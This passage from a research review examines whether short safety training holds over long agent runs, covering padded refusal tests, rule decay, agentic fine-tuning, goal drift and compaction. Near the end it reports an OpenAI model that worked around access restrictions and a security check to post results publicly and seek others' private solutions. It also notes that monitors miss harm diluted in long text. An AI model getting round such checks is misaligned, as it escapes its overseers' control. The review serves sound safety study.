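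The paper finds signs of both properties in earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, a policy succeeded about as often without a planner as with one. In another, agents often succeeded on combinations of start and goal that they had not trained on. The paper notes that this second result is not quite the same as success on longer tasks, since the start and goal in a new combination can still be close together.

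In the same way, an agent can follow some safety rules over a long run by following them in each short stretch. The coding agent obeys "never write to the live database" for 400 steps if it obeys the rule in each of eight 50-step stretches. Training on 50-step episodes could be enough if the agent began every stretch as it would begin a new job.

Rules about totals cannot be split into separate stretches in this way. Suppose the agent may send at most ten customer records to an outside service during the whole run. If it sends five in each of eight stretches, it never exceeds ten within a stretch but sends 40 in all. To follow this rule, it has to keep count across the whole run, and training on separate stretches would not teach it to do so.

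### Training on 300 or 1,500 steps

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, May 2026) reports the most direct comparison of short and long training for safety. One of its test environments, SafeDarkRoom, is a small grid with a hidden goal and hidden hazards. The agent sees only its own position, so it has to learn the layout by trial and error. It receives a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for stepping on a hazard.

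Each attempt lasts at most 30 steps. The agent is a small transformer whose parameters stay fixed during testing, so it improves only by using the record of earlier attempts in its context. Goals and hazards are mostly near the centre of the grid in training and near the edges in testing.

Kwon and colleagues trained one model on sequences of 300 steps, or about 10 attempts, and another on sequences of 1,500 steps, or about 50 attempts. They then gave both models 50 attempts, with up to 1,500 recent steps in context.

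| Model | Reward, attempt 10 | Cost, attempt 10 | Reward, attempt 50 | Cost, attempt 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| Trained on 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

At attempt 10, the model with short training earned more reward and had less than half the cost of the other model. By attempt 50, the short-training model's cost had quadrupled and was more than seven times that of the other model. A developer who stopped testing after 10 attempts would have chosen the model that later did far worse.

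Both models also had a safety check, which Kwon and colleagues call a shield. It predicts the future cost of each possible action and makes the action less likely if that cost exceeds what remains of a set allowance. In the paper's main SafeDarkRoom test, an agent with the shield averaged a cost of 0.87 per attempt, compared with 1.66 for an earlier method without one. But the shield did not stop the cost from rising in the model with short training. Its predictions depend on parts of the network that were trained on the same 300-step sequences, so they may have become less accurate as the history grew. A developer who adds a learned monitor to a coding agent should test the monitor on long runs too.

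The comparison is good evidence that short training can produce a model that looks safer at first and becomes less safe later. It is weaker evidence that safety fails before ability does, because the model's reward also fell, and the model may have lost the ability to use its history. The cost is also not a count of broken rules. In the main tests, agents were allowed a cost of between 1 and 15 per attempt, so a cost of 4.664 could be within the limit. The published error ranges cover variation between test runs, so some of the difference could still come from chance in how the two models trained.

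Kwon and colleagues also tested two simulated robots, Point and Car, on runs much longer than their training sequences. Both had trained on sequences of 1,500 steps, or about 20 attempts, and then made 100 attempts with the context limited to the latest 1,500 steps. Between attempts 20 and 100, Point's cost rose from 1.736 to 11.546 and its reward fell from 0.642 to 0.339. Car's reward fell from 0.911 at attempt 20 to 0.039 at attempt 50. Its cost also fell over that period, from 1.445 to 0.203, but by then it was achieving almost nothing. By attempt 100, its cost had risen to 2.343 and its reward was only 0.045.

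The contexts in this test were never longer than those in training, so their length can't explain the decline, but their contents may. By attempt 100, the context holds only later attempts and no longer includes the first ones, in which the robot explored the layout. Scaffolds that cut old material from a language model's context could cause a similar problem, since what remains may differ from the contexts used in training even when its length does not.

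### Where language models differ

The basic mechanism behind T²ε applies to language models. After supervised fine-tuning on text written by others, an agent continues from text it wrote itself. If it writes something false, it may enter contexts that no training example covered.

The 300-step SafeDarkRoom model had never trained on longer sequences, whereas a large language model has usually trained on long documents before its safety training. To imitate this, researchers could train the small network on 1,500-step sequences for reward alone, then teach it about hazards using only 300-step sequences. If its cost rose late in the test while its reward stayed high, that would be much stronger evidence that safety in particular fails to carry over. Kwon and colleagues trained for reward and cost together, so their experiment cannot separate the two.

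Language models also train on their own outputs, which addresses part of the problem that DAgger solves. However, RLHF usually stops after one reply, and reinforcement learning on tasks mostly rewards finishing them. The coding agent may therefore learn to recover from a failed test but not from a broken safety rule. MOSAIC, the Microsoft Research method described earlier, is closer to DAgger because it judges safety on the agent's own runs, but it gives one reward per run instead of an expert's answer at every step.

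The most important difference may be that a language model can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. The T²ε bound assumes no recovery. At an error rate of 0.0005, the coding agent would make 0.2 mistakes on average in 400 steps. If it repaired each one within five steps, the expected number of bad steps would be at most one instead of 80. Pretraining data contains many examples of people correcting errors, and in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

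Recovery is harder when the mistake is a safety violation, because a violation such as a forbidden write to the live database may make a test pass.

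## Whether refusals hold in long contexts

The most direct way to test whether short safety training covers long texts is to take a harmful request that a model usually refuses, surround it with thousands of tokens of other material, and check whether the model still refuses. Researchers can set up these padding tests easily because the filler can be anything from novels to random words, and they don't have to build working tools for an agent, such as a payment service. The tests also separate the effect of token count from the other ways in which an agent's run is longer than a chat.

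### Harmful tasks padded to 200,000 tokens

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm to 200,000 tokens, the length of the coding agent's whole run. The public part of AgentHarm has 44 distinct tasks, such as faking a video of two politicians and posting it as real. The researchers used the easiest version of each, which spells out the steps and names the first tool to call, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty. The tools were simulated. A rubric scored how much of the task the agent completed, and a language model judged whether it had refused.

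The filler was of four kinds: random tokens, fiction, articles and textbooks on the task's general topic, and descriptions of other tasks that the model was supposed to ignore. It went either before or after the task. The main results are for random tokens placed after it:

| Model and maximum context | Refusals of harmful tasks | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
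| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero |
| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000, the longest test | Stable up to 10,000, the longest test |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |

The range for Grok 4 Fast comes from an inconsistency in the paper. In the abstract, the refusal rate falls from about 80% to about 10%, but in the results section the rate at 200,000 tokens is half the starting rate, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell in both versions, but 10% would mean the model had almost stopped refusing.

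The models also had different judges. GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three of them, including itself. GPT-5 often offers a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright, which GPT-4.1-nano missed, so Hadeliya and colleagues used GPT-4o with a stricter prompt to judge GPT-5. GPT-5's steady refusals are encouraging, but because its judge was different, they don't show how much safer it is than the other models.

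GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost ability more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. Filler before the task is closer to a long chat in which a user suddenly asks for something harmful, while filler after it is closer to the coding agent's situation at step 300.

In a small share of cases, the agent called at least one tool before it refused. These late refusals became relatively more common with longer padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. In a chat, a refusal in the second paragraph is usually soon enough, but an agent that refuses at its third tool call may already have collected the personal data it was asked to misuse.

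### When more refusals don't mean more safety

GPT-4.1-nano refused eight times as many harmful tasks with long padding as without. The increase may come from the model failing to follow the task rather than from safer behaviour.

Suppose the model still refuses 5% of harmful tasks because they are harmful. Suppose also that in 37% of runs with long padding, it gets confused and replies that it can't help, whether or not the task is harmful. The judge counts both kinds of reply as refusals, so the refusal rate would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.63, or about 40%, on harmful tasks and 37% on harmless ones. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 5 percentage points to 3, so the model would be slightly worse at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones.

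The halved success rate on harmless tasks fits this explanation, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. But this can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1-nano was even less capable at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, yet refused less often.

Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused fewer harmful tasks with long padding. It also completed less of them, because by 200,000 tokens it could not complete even harmless tasks, so its weaker refusals did little damage in this test. A successor that worked well at 200,000 tokens and refused no more often would complete more of the harmful tasks.

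Developers running a padding test therefore need to include harmless tasks of the same length and difficulty as the harmful ones, and to report refusals and completions for both. A developer who saw only the refusal rate for harmful tasks would have judged GPT-4.1-nano safer in long contexts than in short ones, and would probably have been wrong.

### Length or content

The topic of the filler can also weaken refusals. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used realistic documents instead of padding. Hired workers found web pages on topics such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias, then wrote a request about each page that might draw an unsafe reply. The documents in the resulting 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens. Sixteen models from 2024 and earlier answered each request without the document, with the document before the request, and with the document after it.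 Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with a different role, judged the replies, with 92% accuracy on a hand-checked set of 500.

Every model was less safe with the documents. The largest fall was for Llama-3.1-8B, from 74.2% safe replies to 13.4%.

The method of scoring exaggerates these falls. With a document, a model passed a case only if both replies were safe, one for each position of the request. Without a document, it needed only one safe reply. A model whose replies are safe 70% of the time would score 70% in the short test and 49% in the long one, if its two replies were independent, even if the document had no effect at all. The last column below makes this calculation for five of the models:

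| Model | Safe without the document | Safe with the document | Expected from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring rule could explain the whole fall for Mixtral and most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It explains less if a model's two replies to the same request tend to agree, as they probably do. But the result for Llama-3.1-8B is about 42 points lower than the rule predicts, which is far too low for the rule to explain.

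Lu and colleagues then tested content and length separately on two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models. To test content, they paired each of 400 requests with its own relevant document, a document on another safety topic, or random words, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the relevant document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The kind of document affected the Llama models less than the GPT-4o models.

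To test the effect of length, the researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and cut each document into 100-word paragraphs. GPT-4o mini rated how relevant each paragraph was, and the researchers built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the document grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with only 500 words of highly relevant text, and adding more made little difference. If this test used the same scoring rule, requiring a second safe reply would explain some of the initial drop in the GPT-4o models, but not the steady decline in the Llama models.

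Shorter documents in this test also contained a higher share of relevant text. If relevant text makes models unsafe, as the content test suggests, this would have made the short documents look worse and hidden some of the effect of length.

Safety classifiers, which flag harmful text, show a related pattern. *LongGuard* (2026) tested how often they catch an unsafe passage in texts of 250 to 32,000 tokens. When harmless filler made the text longer, the share caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the researchers instead repeated the unsafe passage, keeping its proportion of the text constant, the share fell only from about 85% to about 68%. Dilution by harmless text therefore reduced detection more than length did. This is a problem for using such a classifier to monitor the coding agent, because a single forbidden command would be a tiny fraction of 200,000 tokens.

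*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar control for agents that save notes on past tasks and reuse them. These agents carried out more harmful requests with the notes in their context. When the researchers removed the notes and lengthened the instructions by the same amount, the agents were about as safe as they had been without notes. Added length alone had little effect, although the notes may have been short compared with a long run.

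In all of these controls, the same number of tokens can do almost no damage to refusals or quite a lot, depending on what the tokens contain. A developer who pads harmful requests with novels and finds no effect therefore still knows little about whether refusals hold in contexts full of error messages.

### Harmful aims that nobody states

In the tests so far, the user asks openly for something harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful aims that a model could work out only by combining hints scattered through its context. The final question was always the same and sounded harmless. As a control, they put the harmful request into the context word for word. They used 100 requests, with passages from books as filler.

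| Average share of safe replies | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Harmful aim to be inferred | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Without filler, the refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower when the model had to infer the aim than when the context stated it. Adding filler lowered the rate by a further 13 points when the model had to infer the aim, and by 5 points when the context stated it. Most of the effect of length appeared by 16,000 tokens, so the decline would not obviously continue to 150,000.

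Results for stated requests also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of these requests at any length. Gemini 3 Flash's safe replies fell from 100% to 55% as the text got longer, which accounts for more than half of the average drop. When the aim had to be inferred, safe replies fell from 91% to 40% for GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but rose from 44% to 60% for Qwen3-Next.

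The standard for "safe" was weak. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for completely fulfilling the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. A model that missed the request in 64,000 tokens of fiction therefore scored as safe, which may have made the results for stated requests look better than they should. GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, handled 95% of stated harmless requests correctly without filler but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of it.

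In the tests of inferred aims, the same model combined the hints correctly in 95% to 100% of harmless cases at every length, but its share of safe replies to harmful ones fell from 89% to 48%. This is better evidence than the AgentHarm results that length can weaken safe behaviour without weakening the relevant ability.

More reasoning before the answer helped most in long contexts. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies 12% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, 40% on the middle one and 63% on the highest. Fu and colleagues examined GPT-oss-20b's reasoning at 16,000 tokens for signs of what went wrong. On the lowest setting, the model put the pieces together without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of cases, compared with 13% on the highest. A model can therefore have a concept of harm and fail to apply it because it doesn't consider what it has just worked out.

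Extra safety training helped less than the results on openly harmful requests suggested. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained to be safer. Both replied safely whenever a request stated its harmful aim, but only 82% and 55% of their replies were safe when the aim had to be inferred. They also refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts in a separate test, up from under 2%. The training had come closer to teaching the models to refuse requests that look harmful than to avoid helping with harm.

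### Rules that the user states once

A long context can also weaken rules that are stated only in that context, such as the programmer's ban on touching the live customer database. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a file with eight formatting rules near the start of a debugging job. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

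Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included the incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules in 363 trials. The contexts were at most about 35,000 tokens long. Across all the trials, rule-breaking was predicted by the number of tokens but not by the number of turns.

Some trials added about 10,000 tokens describing cloud-computing tools, which led models to break more rules. For two models, Gamage replaced these descriptions with ones of harmless monitoring tools that were, if anything, slightly longer. The content of the original descriptions, rather than their length, explained between 62% and 100% of their effect.

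Gamage attributes the split between requirements and prohibitions to the model paying less attention to the policy file as the context grows, but the experiment doesn't test this directly. Each reply with an incident number may also give the model an example to copy in the next one, while a reply without bullet points doesn't remind it that they are forbidden. In that case, prohibitions, including the ban on touching the live database, would depend more heavily on the original instruction.

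Safety training doesn't discourage bullet points, so this experiment measures how well a model keeps following instructions. A model might follow a ban on leaking passwords for longer, because safety training also discourages leaking them. Gamage expects compliance with such rules to decline in the same way but has not tested them.

The database rule is closer to the ones in Shen and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule more often after a long history unless the user repeated the rule. For all seven models tested, having to find the rule in the history reduced safety more when the history was long. Repeating the instruction is an easy remedy for rules of this kind, and a scaffold can do it automatically.

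### Training on long safety examples

If safety training on short examples doesn't fully carry over to long contexts, developers could add long examples. Meta did this in 2024 because researchers had found that filling a context with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests weakens a model's refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta fine-tuned its models on contexts that contained such examples but ended with a safe reply. This made attacks with as many as 256 examples largely ineffective, with little or no increase in refusals of harmless requests.

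Meta also tested whether Llama 3 answered safely when users asked questions about long documents that contained exploitable information. The largest model gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer unnecessary refusals than one competing system. It was safer than a second system but refused more harmless questions. Nobody outside Meta can reproduce the tests, because they are internal and the competitors are anonymous. The results show that long examples can fix a known weakness, but Meta does not report what would have happened with short examples alone.

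Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *LongSafety*, which is unrelated to Lu's paper of the same title. They built 17,000 training examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, in which a model safely answers a question about a long text. They also made a short version with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. Their test, LongSafetyBench, has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The score below is the percentage of questions for which the model chose the safe and relevant answer.

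| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF and ordinary long-text data | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails and ordinary long-text data | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| Short version and ordinary long-text data | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Long version and ordinary long-text data | 54.5 | 63.7 |
| Long version only | 50.6 | 66.5 |

The short version produced more than 60% of the long version's improvement in the same mixture, so much of what the models learned about safe answers from short examples carried over to long texts. The standard short datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, hardly helped. The difference between suitable and standard short examples was larger than that between short and long ones, which supports Anthropic's decision to change the kind of safety data before its length.

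Length still seems to have helped, by 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen, but adding ordinary long-text data to the long version moved the scores by about as much, up for Llama and down for Qwen. Also, in some tasks the harmful material was in the long text, so removing the text removed that material too. The short version may have done worse because it had no examples of harmful material inside a document.

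The long examples may have taught the models to spot harm among other text, rather than mainly to stay safe in long texts. That would also explain why they helped so much on SALAD-Bench, a test of short requests that attackers have disguised. Llama scored 13.8 after training on the short version of the examples and 33.7 after the long version, and Qwen's scores were 14.7 and 35.7.

The researchers limited training texts to 32,000 tokens and then raised the limit in the test. With the limit at 128,000 tokens, training on the long version improved Qwen's score from 49.6 to 64.6, but Llama's only from 49.3 to 50.7. The test questions averaged just 41,900 tokens to begin with, so most were probably far shorter than the limit. The test also measures whether a model can recognise a safe answer, which is easier than writing one and much easier than behaving safely for 400 steps.

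### What filler can't stand in for

A padding test changes how much a model reads before it makes a decision. If GPT-5 refuses a harmful task after 150,000 random tokens, then that much text doesn't by itself break its refusals. But filler such as a novel or a Wikipedia article contains no record of the model's own earlier choices, or of a theory it formed about a bug. The experiment proposed earlier, which puts the same decision early and late in one job, would include such a record.

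There is evidence that real agent work affects safety differently from filler. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, let agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks with simulated tools, such as checking a bank balance or listing files, then gave them one of 400 harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent carried out the request or intended to. All seven open models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely in 6% of cases with no earlier tasks, 39% after one and 58% after 20.

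The researchers also replaced both the tasks and the agent's replies with random text, which turns the experiment into a padding test:

| Safe behaviour | No earlier tasks | After 20 real tasks | After 20 turns of random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 92% | 85% |

A developer who tested Qwen3-30B only with random text would have concluded that a longer context makes no difference to its safety, but 20 real tasks made the model much safer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same test would have led the developer to overestimate the improvement. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer can't correct a test that uses random text by assuming that real histories are always safer or always more dangerous.

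All seven models were least safe with no earlier tasks. If they had learned to refuse harmful requests only when these come early in a short context, they should have been safest then, so the results are also evidence against the simplest version of the worry about short training. The move from chat to tools, which happens at the first step, seems to have been a bigger problem for these models than the tasks that followed.

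Whether the benefit would extend to the coding agent is less clear. Sun and colleagues found that the user's ordinary requests contributed more to safety than the agent's own replies. When they replaced each reply with a short agreeable phrase such as "Sure, I can help", Llama-3.3-70B behaved safely even more often, in 86% of cases, although changing the replies made agents worse at ordinary work. Sun and colleagues suspect that a series of normal requests reminds the model that it is acting as an agent and should be careful. If they are right, the coding agent would miss most of these reminders, because it gets one request from the programmer and then works for 400 steps without another.

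## Safe behaviour of agents over many steps, in tests and in use

Turning a chat model into an agent changes its tools and setting as well as the length of its runs. Most tests of agents change all three at once, so a poor result may have little to do with length.

When Hadeliya and colleagues ran AgentHarm's malicious tasks without padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused few of them, while Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 refused most. All three had tools, so having tools doesn't by itself stop a model from refusing, at least when the user openly asks for something harmful.

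### Training on harmless agent work

Some of the damage may happen when developers train a model to use tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on harmless demonstrations of ordinary agent work, either browsing websites or solving problems by writing code. They then tested the models' ability on harmless tasks and their safety on harmful ones, such as buying cocaine.

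| Before → after fine-tuning | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 33% → 64% | 26% → 7% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5% → 17% | 21% → 55% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 49% → 60% | 3% → 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
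| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the fine-tuning. Part of the increase must come from greater ability, because a model that can barely operate a website also fails when it tries to do harm there. But Llama-3.1-8B was no better at harmless code tasks after the training, and it completed about 50% more harmful ones. This is the table's best evidence that something other than ability changed, although the harmless and harmful tasks come from different tests.

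Refusals did not fall in every case. Qwen2.5-7B refused more harmful web tasks than before, but the percentages are consistent with a test of only 73 tasks, which would mean its refusals rose from two to eight.

The change seems to begin with the opening tokens, where safety training often has most of its effect. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot". In one example from Hahm and colleagues, the fine-tuned model has a 99% probability of opening with "#", which begins a short note on what to click, and it then clicks. The model had apparently learned from the demonstrations to start on the task at once.

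Forcing the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful web task, but it also lowered the share of harmless web tasks it completed from 22% to 10%. The model still carried out 48% of the harmful code tasks, down from 63%. Longer opening sentences, written by another model and selected by a search, worked better. A typical one commits the agent to helping with constructive tasks and refusing harmful ones. The longer openings raised refusals by an average of 66 percentage points on the web and 45 in code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points.

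A scaffold could insert such a sentence at every step, so it would be as close to the agent's next action at step 300 as at step 1. The sentence would probably help less with the customer database, because it is an instruction to refuse harmful requests and the coding agent receives none.

### A fund manager that has to change course

The most detailed study of whether agents keep to an assignment over a long run uses a simulated investment fund. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) told an agent to manage the fund with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Some stocks fitted this goal, and others fitted a competing one, such as maximising profit. In each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and used most of its tools at least once. Sixty-four quarters took just over 90,000 tokens, as much text as about 180 steps of the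 coding agent.

The researchers measured goal drift by comparing two runs. Let φ_b be the share of its available budget that the agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, and φ_e the share in the run being tested. The drift score is

φ_b − φ_e

or zero if the agent did at least as well as in the undisturbed run. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Each score is an average over 20 pairs of runs.

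In one experiment, the agent worked for 30 quarters while receiving emails and news articles that favoured the competing goal but did not order the agent to adopt it. The four models, all from 2024, ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

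Not all of this drift was clearly unsafe. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit (with scores above 0.9), and they drifted towards lower emissions. Messages also worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which are the qualities RLHF is meant to teach. An agent may therefore abandon its assignment partly because of its safety training.

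These scores also show little about how the rate changed from quarter to quarter, because the score at quarter n covers the whole period up to n. If an agent had the same budget every quarter and bought only the right stocks for 20 quarters, then only the wrong ones for the next ten, its score would be about 0.33, although it was failing completely by the end.

A second experiment is a better test of the effect of length. Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to switch to low emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. They varied the length of this first phase, up to 64 quarters, and measured drift over the next ten. Because every agent was measured over the same number of quarters, a higher drift score after a longer first phase means a higher failure rate, not just more chances to fail.

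Drift grew with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini was already drifting substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with extra pressure from emails. It was only slightly slow to sell its old stocks in the hardest conditions. By the rule of three used earlier, zero failures in 240 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.25%, but it is still a clear null result for a model that is now two years old.

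A coding agent would face a similar switch if the programmer let it write to the live database for the first hour and then forbade further writes. By then its context would contain many successful writes.

### Copying the history

To find out why longer first phases caused more drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was then much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. The number of tokens between the instruction and the decision therefore explains little of the effect.

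They next left the user's messages in place but replaced the agent's own earlier replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of what they appear to have done before. However, a model that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum score without having adopted the profit goal. Most correlations between this drift and the original drift were also not statistically significant. The researchers first call the result suggestive, which is about right, but their later claim that pattern-matching is the primary mechanism is too strong.

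In another test, models continued each other's work. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some wrong stocks when it took over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done when continuing from its own history. Most of the individual differences were again not significant.

A follow-up study, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found the same effect in newer models. In a trading simulation, recent agents kept to a profit goal even under pressure to drift. But when their context began with the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. How well a model followed the priority order of its instructions poorly predicted whether it would resist.

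If models copy the behaviour in their histories, failures at different steps are not independent. A slip at step 40 would raise the risk of another at step 41, while 40 careful steps might lower it. A strong model could also copy bad behaviour from a cheaper model that the scaffold uses for routine steps.

Models' tendency to copy their own earlier behaviour may also explain why two experiments appear to conflict. Gamage found that models kept doing what a rule required but gradually ignored what it forbade. In the fund experiment, agents were worse at selling their old stocks, which was required, than at avoiding wrong purchases. But each earlier reply from Gamage's models contained an example of the required behaviour, whereas the fund agents had held the stocks they now had to sell throughout the first phase.

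The agents' answers about their goals are consistent with the weaker ones having lost track of their instructions. At the end of the runs that combined a change of goal with pressure, the researchers asked each agent what goal it was following. GPT-4o mini named a wrong or mixed goal in a large majority of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Reminders would help less if an agent still knew the right goal and chose to ignore it.

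Firmer goals would not always be good. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent's inability to hold a goal over a long context currently limits the risk from deceptive agents. If training accidentally gives an agent a bad goal, resistance to drift would help it keep that goal.

### When a summary removes the rule

*Governance Decay* (2026) tests what happens to rules when a scaffold replaces old context with a summary, a process called compaction, across nine tasks and seven models. Each session starts with a rule, continues with harmless work until the scaffold has to compact the context, and ends with a request whose natural completion would break the rule. The last message contains everything the agent needs to act, and a program checks the action itself, for example whether an email went to an address outside the company.

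After compaction, violations rose by 62 percentage points for a rule against sending email outside the company, by 67 points for a rule that emails must be in English, and by 43 points for a $100 spending limit. Such rules are specific to an organisation, and a model has little basis for predicting them. Compaction did not reduce compliance with safety norms that models already follow without an instruction.

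This is the most encouraging result so far for short safety training. A model can't follow an arbitrary spending limit that is missing from its context, but it can apparently still refuse what it learned to refuse in training. The coding agent's ban on touching the customer database is an intermediate case, because the ban comes from the user but models have probably also learned in training to be careful with live customer data.

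A scaffold can protect such rules by repeating them word for word. STAR-Guard, a system from Shen and colleagues, finds the earlier rules that apply to the agent's next action and puts them back into the context. A program with fixed criteria then checks the proposed action before the scaffold carries it out. This check doesn't depend on the model's disposition, but it can enforce only the rules that someone has written into it.

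### Whether the rate rises

Few studies publish a failure rate for each step, but several test the same decision, or the same number of decisions, after different histories, which gives much the same information.

| Study | Histories compared | Result at the tested decision |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Up to 64 simulated quarters | Drift rose with length, but was almost absent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
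| *Governance Decay* | Full or compacted | Up to 67 points more violations of company rules, while trained safety norms held |
| Shen and colleagues | Short, or about 6,000 tokens | Unsafe actions by GPT-5.5 rose from 1.0% to 12.4% |
| Gamage | 5 to 25 turns | Prohibitions weakened in some models, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules |
| Sun and colleagues | 0 to 20 earlier tasks | All seven models handled harmful requests more safely |

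The rate can therefore rise, stay level or fall. It rose only in tests of goals or rules given to the model during the run. In tests of openly harmful requests, or of norms that models follow anyway, safety held or improved. On this evidence, long runs weaken the effect of instructions more than the effect of safety training.

However, the runs in these studies were much shorter than the coding agent's 400 steps. The longest was about 180 steps, and it used models from 2024. None of the studies tests whether an agent would break an unstated norm to finish a task it has spent hours on.

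### OpenAI's long-running model

Evidence from long agent runs comes mainly from companies. In July 2026, OpenAI described its limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. While staff were using it, the model did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had failed to catch.

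In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It was told to post the results only on OpenAI's internal Slack, but the benchmark's guidelines called for public submissions. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access and then submitted the results publicly. Other participants used its method before OpenAI withdrew the submission. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

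In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them. When a security check blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the check and openly stated that it was doing so, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can stop a session, because steps that each look harmless may add up to something unacceptable. It then restored limited access.

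OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This finding bears directly on horizon mismatch and agrees with the experiments on lost rules. The result is important if it holds up, but OpenAI doesn't give failure rates before and after the training or say how long the runs were, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training helped.

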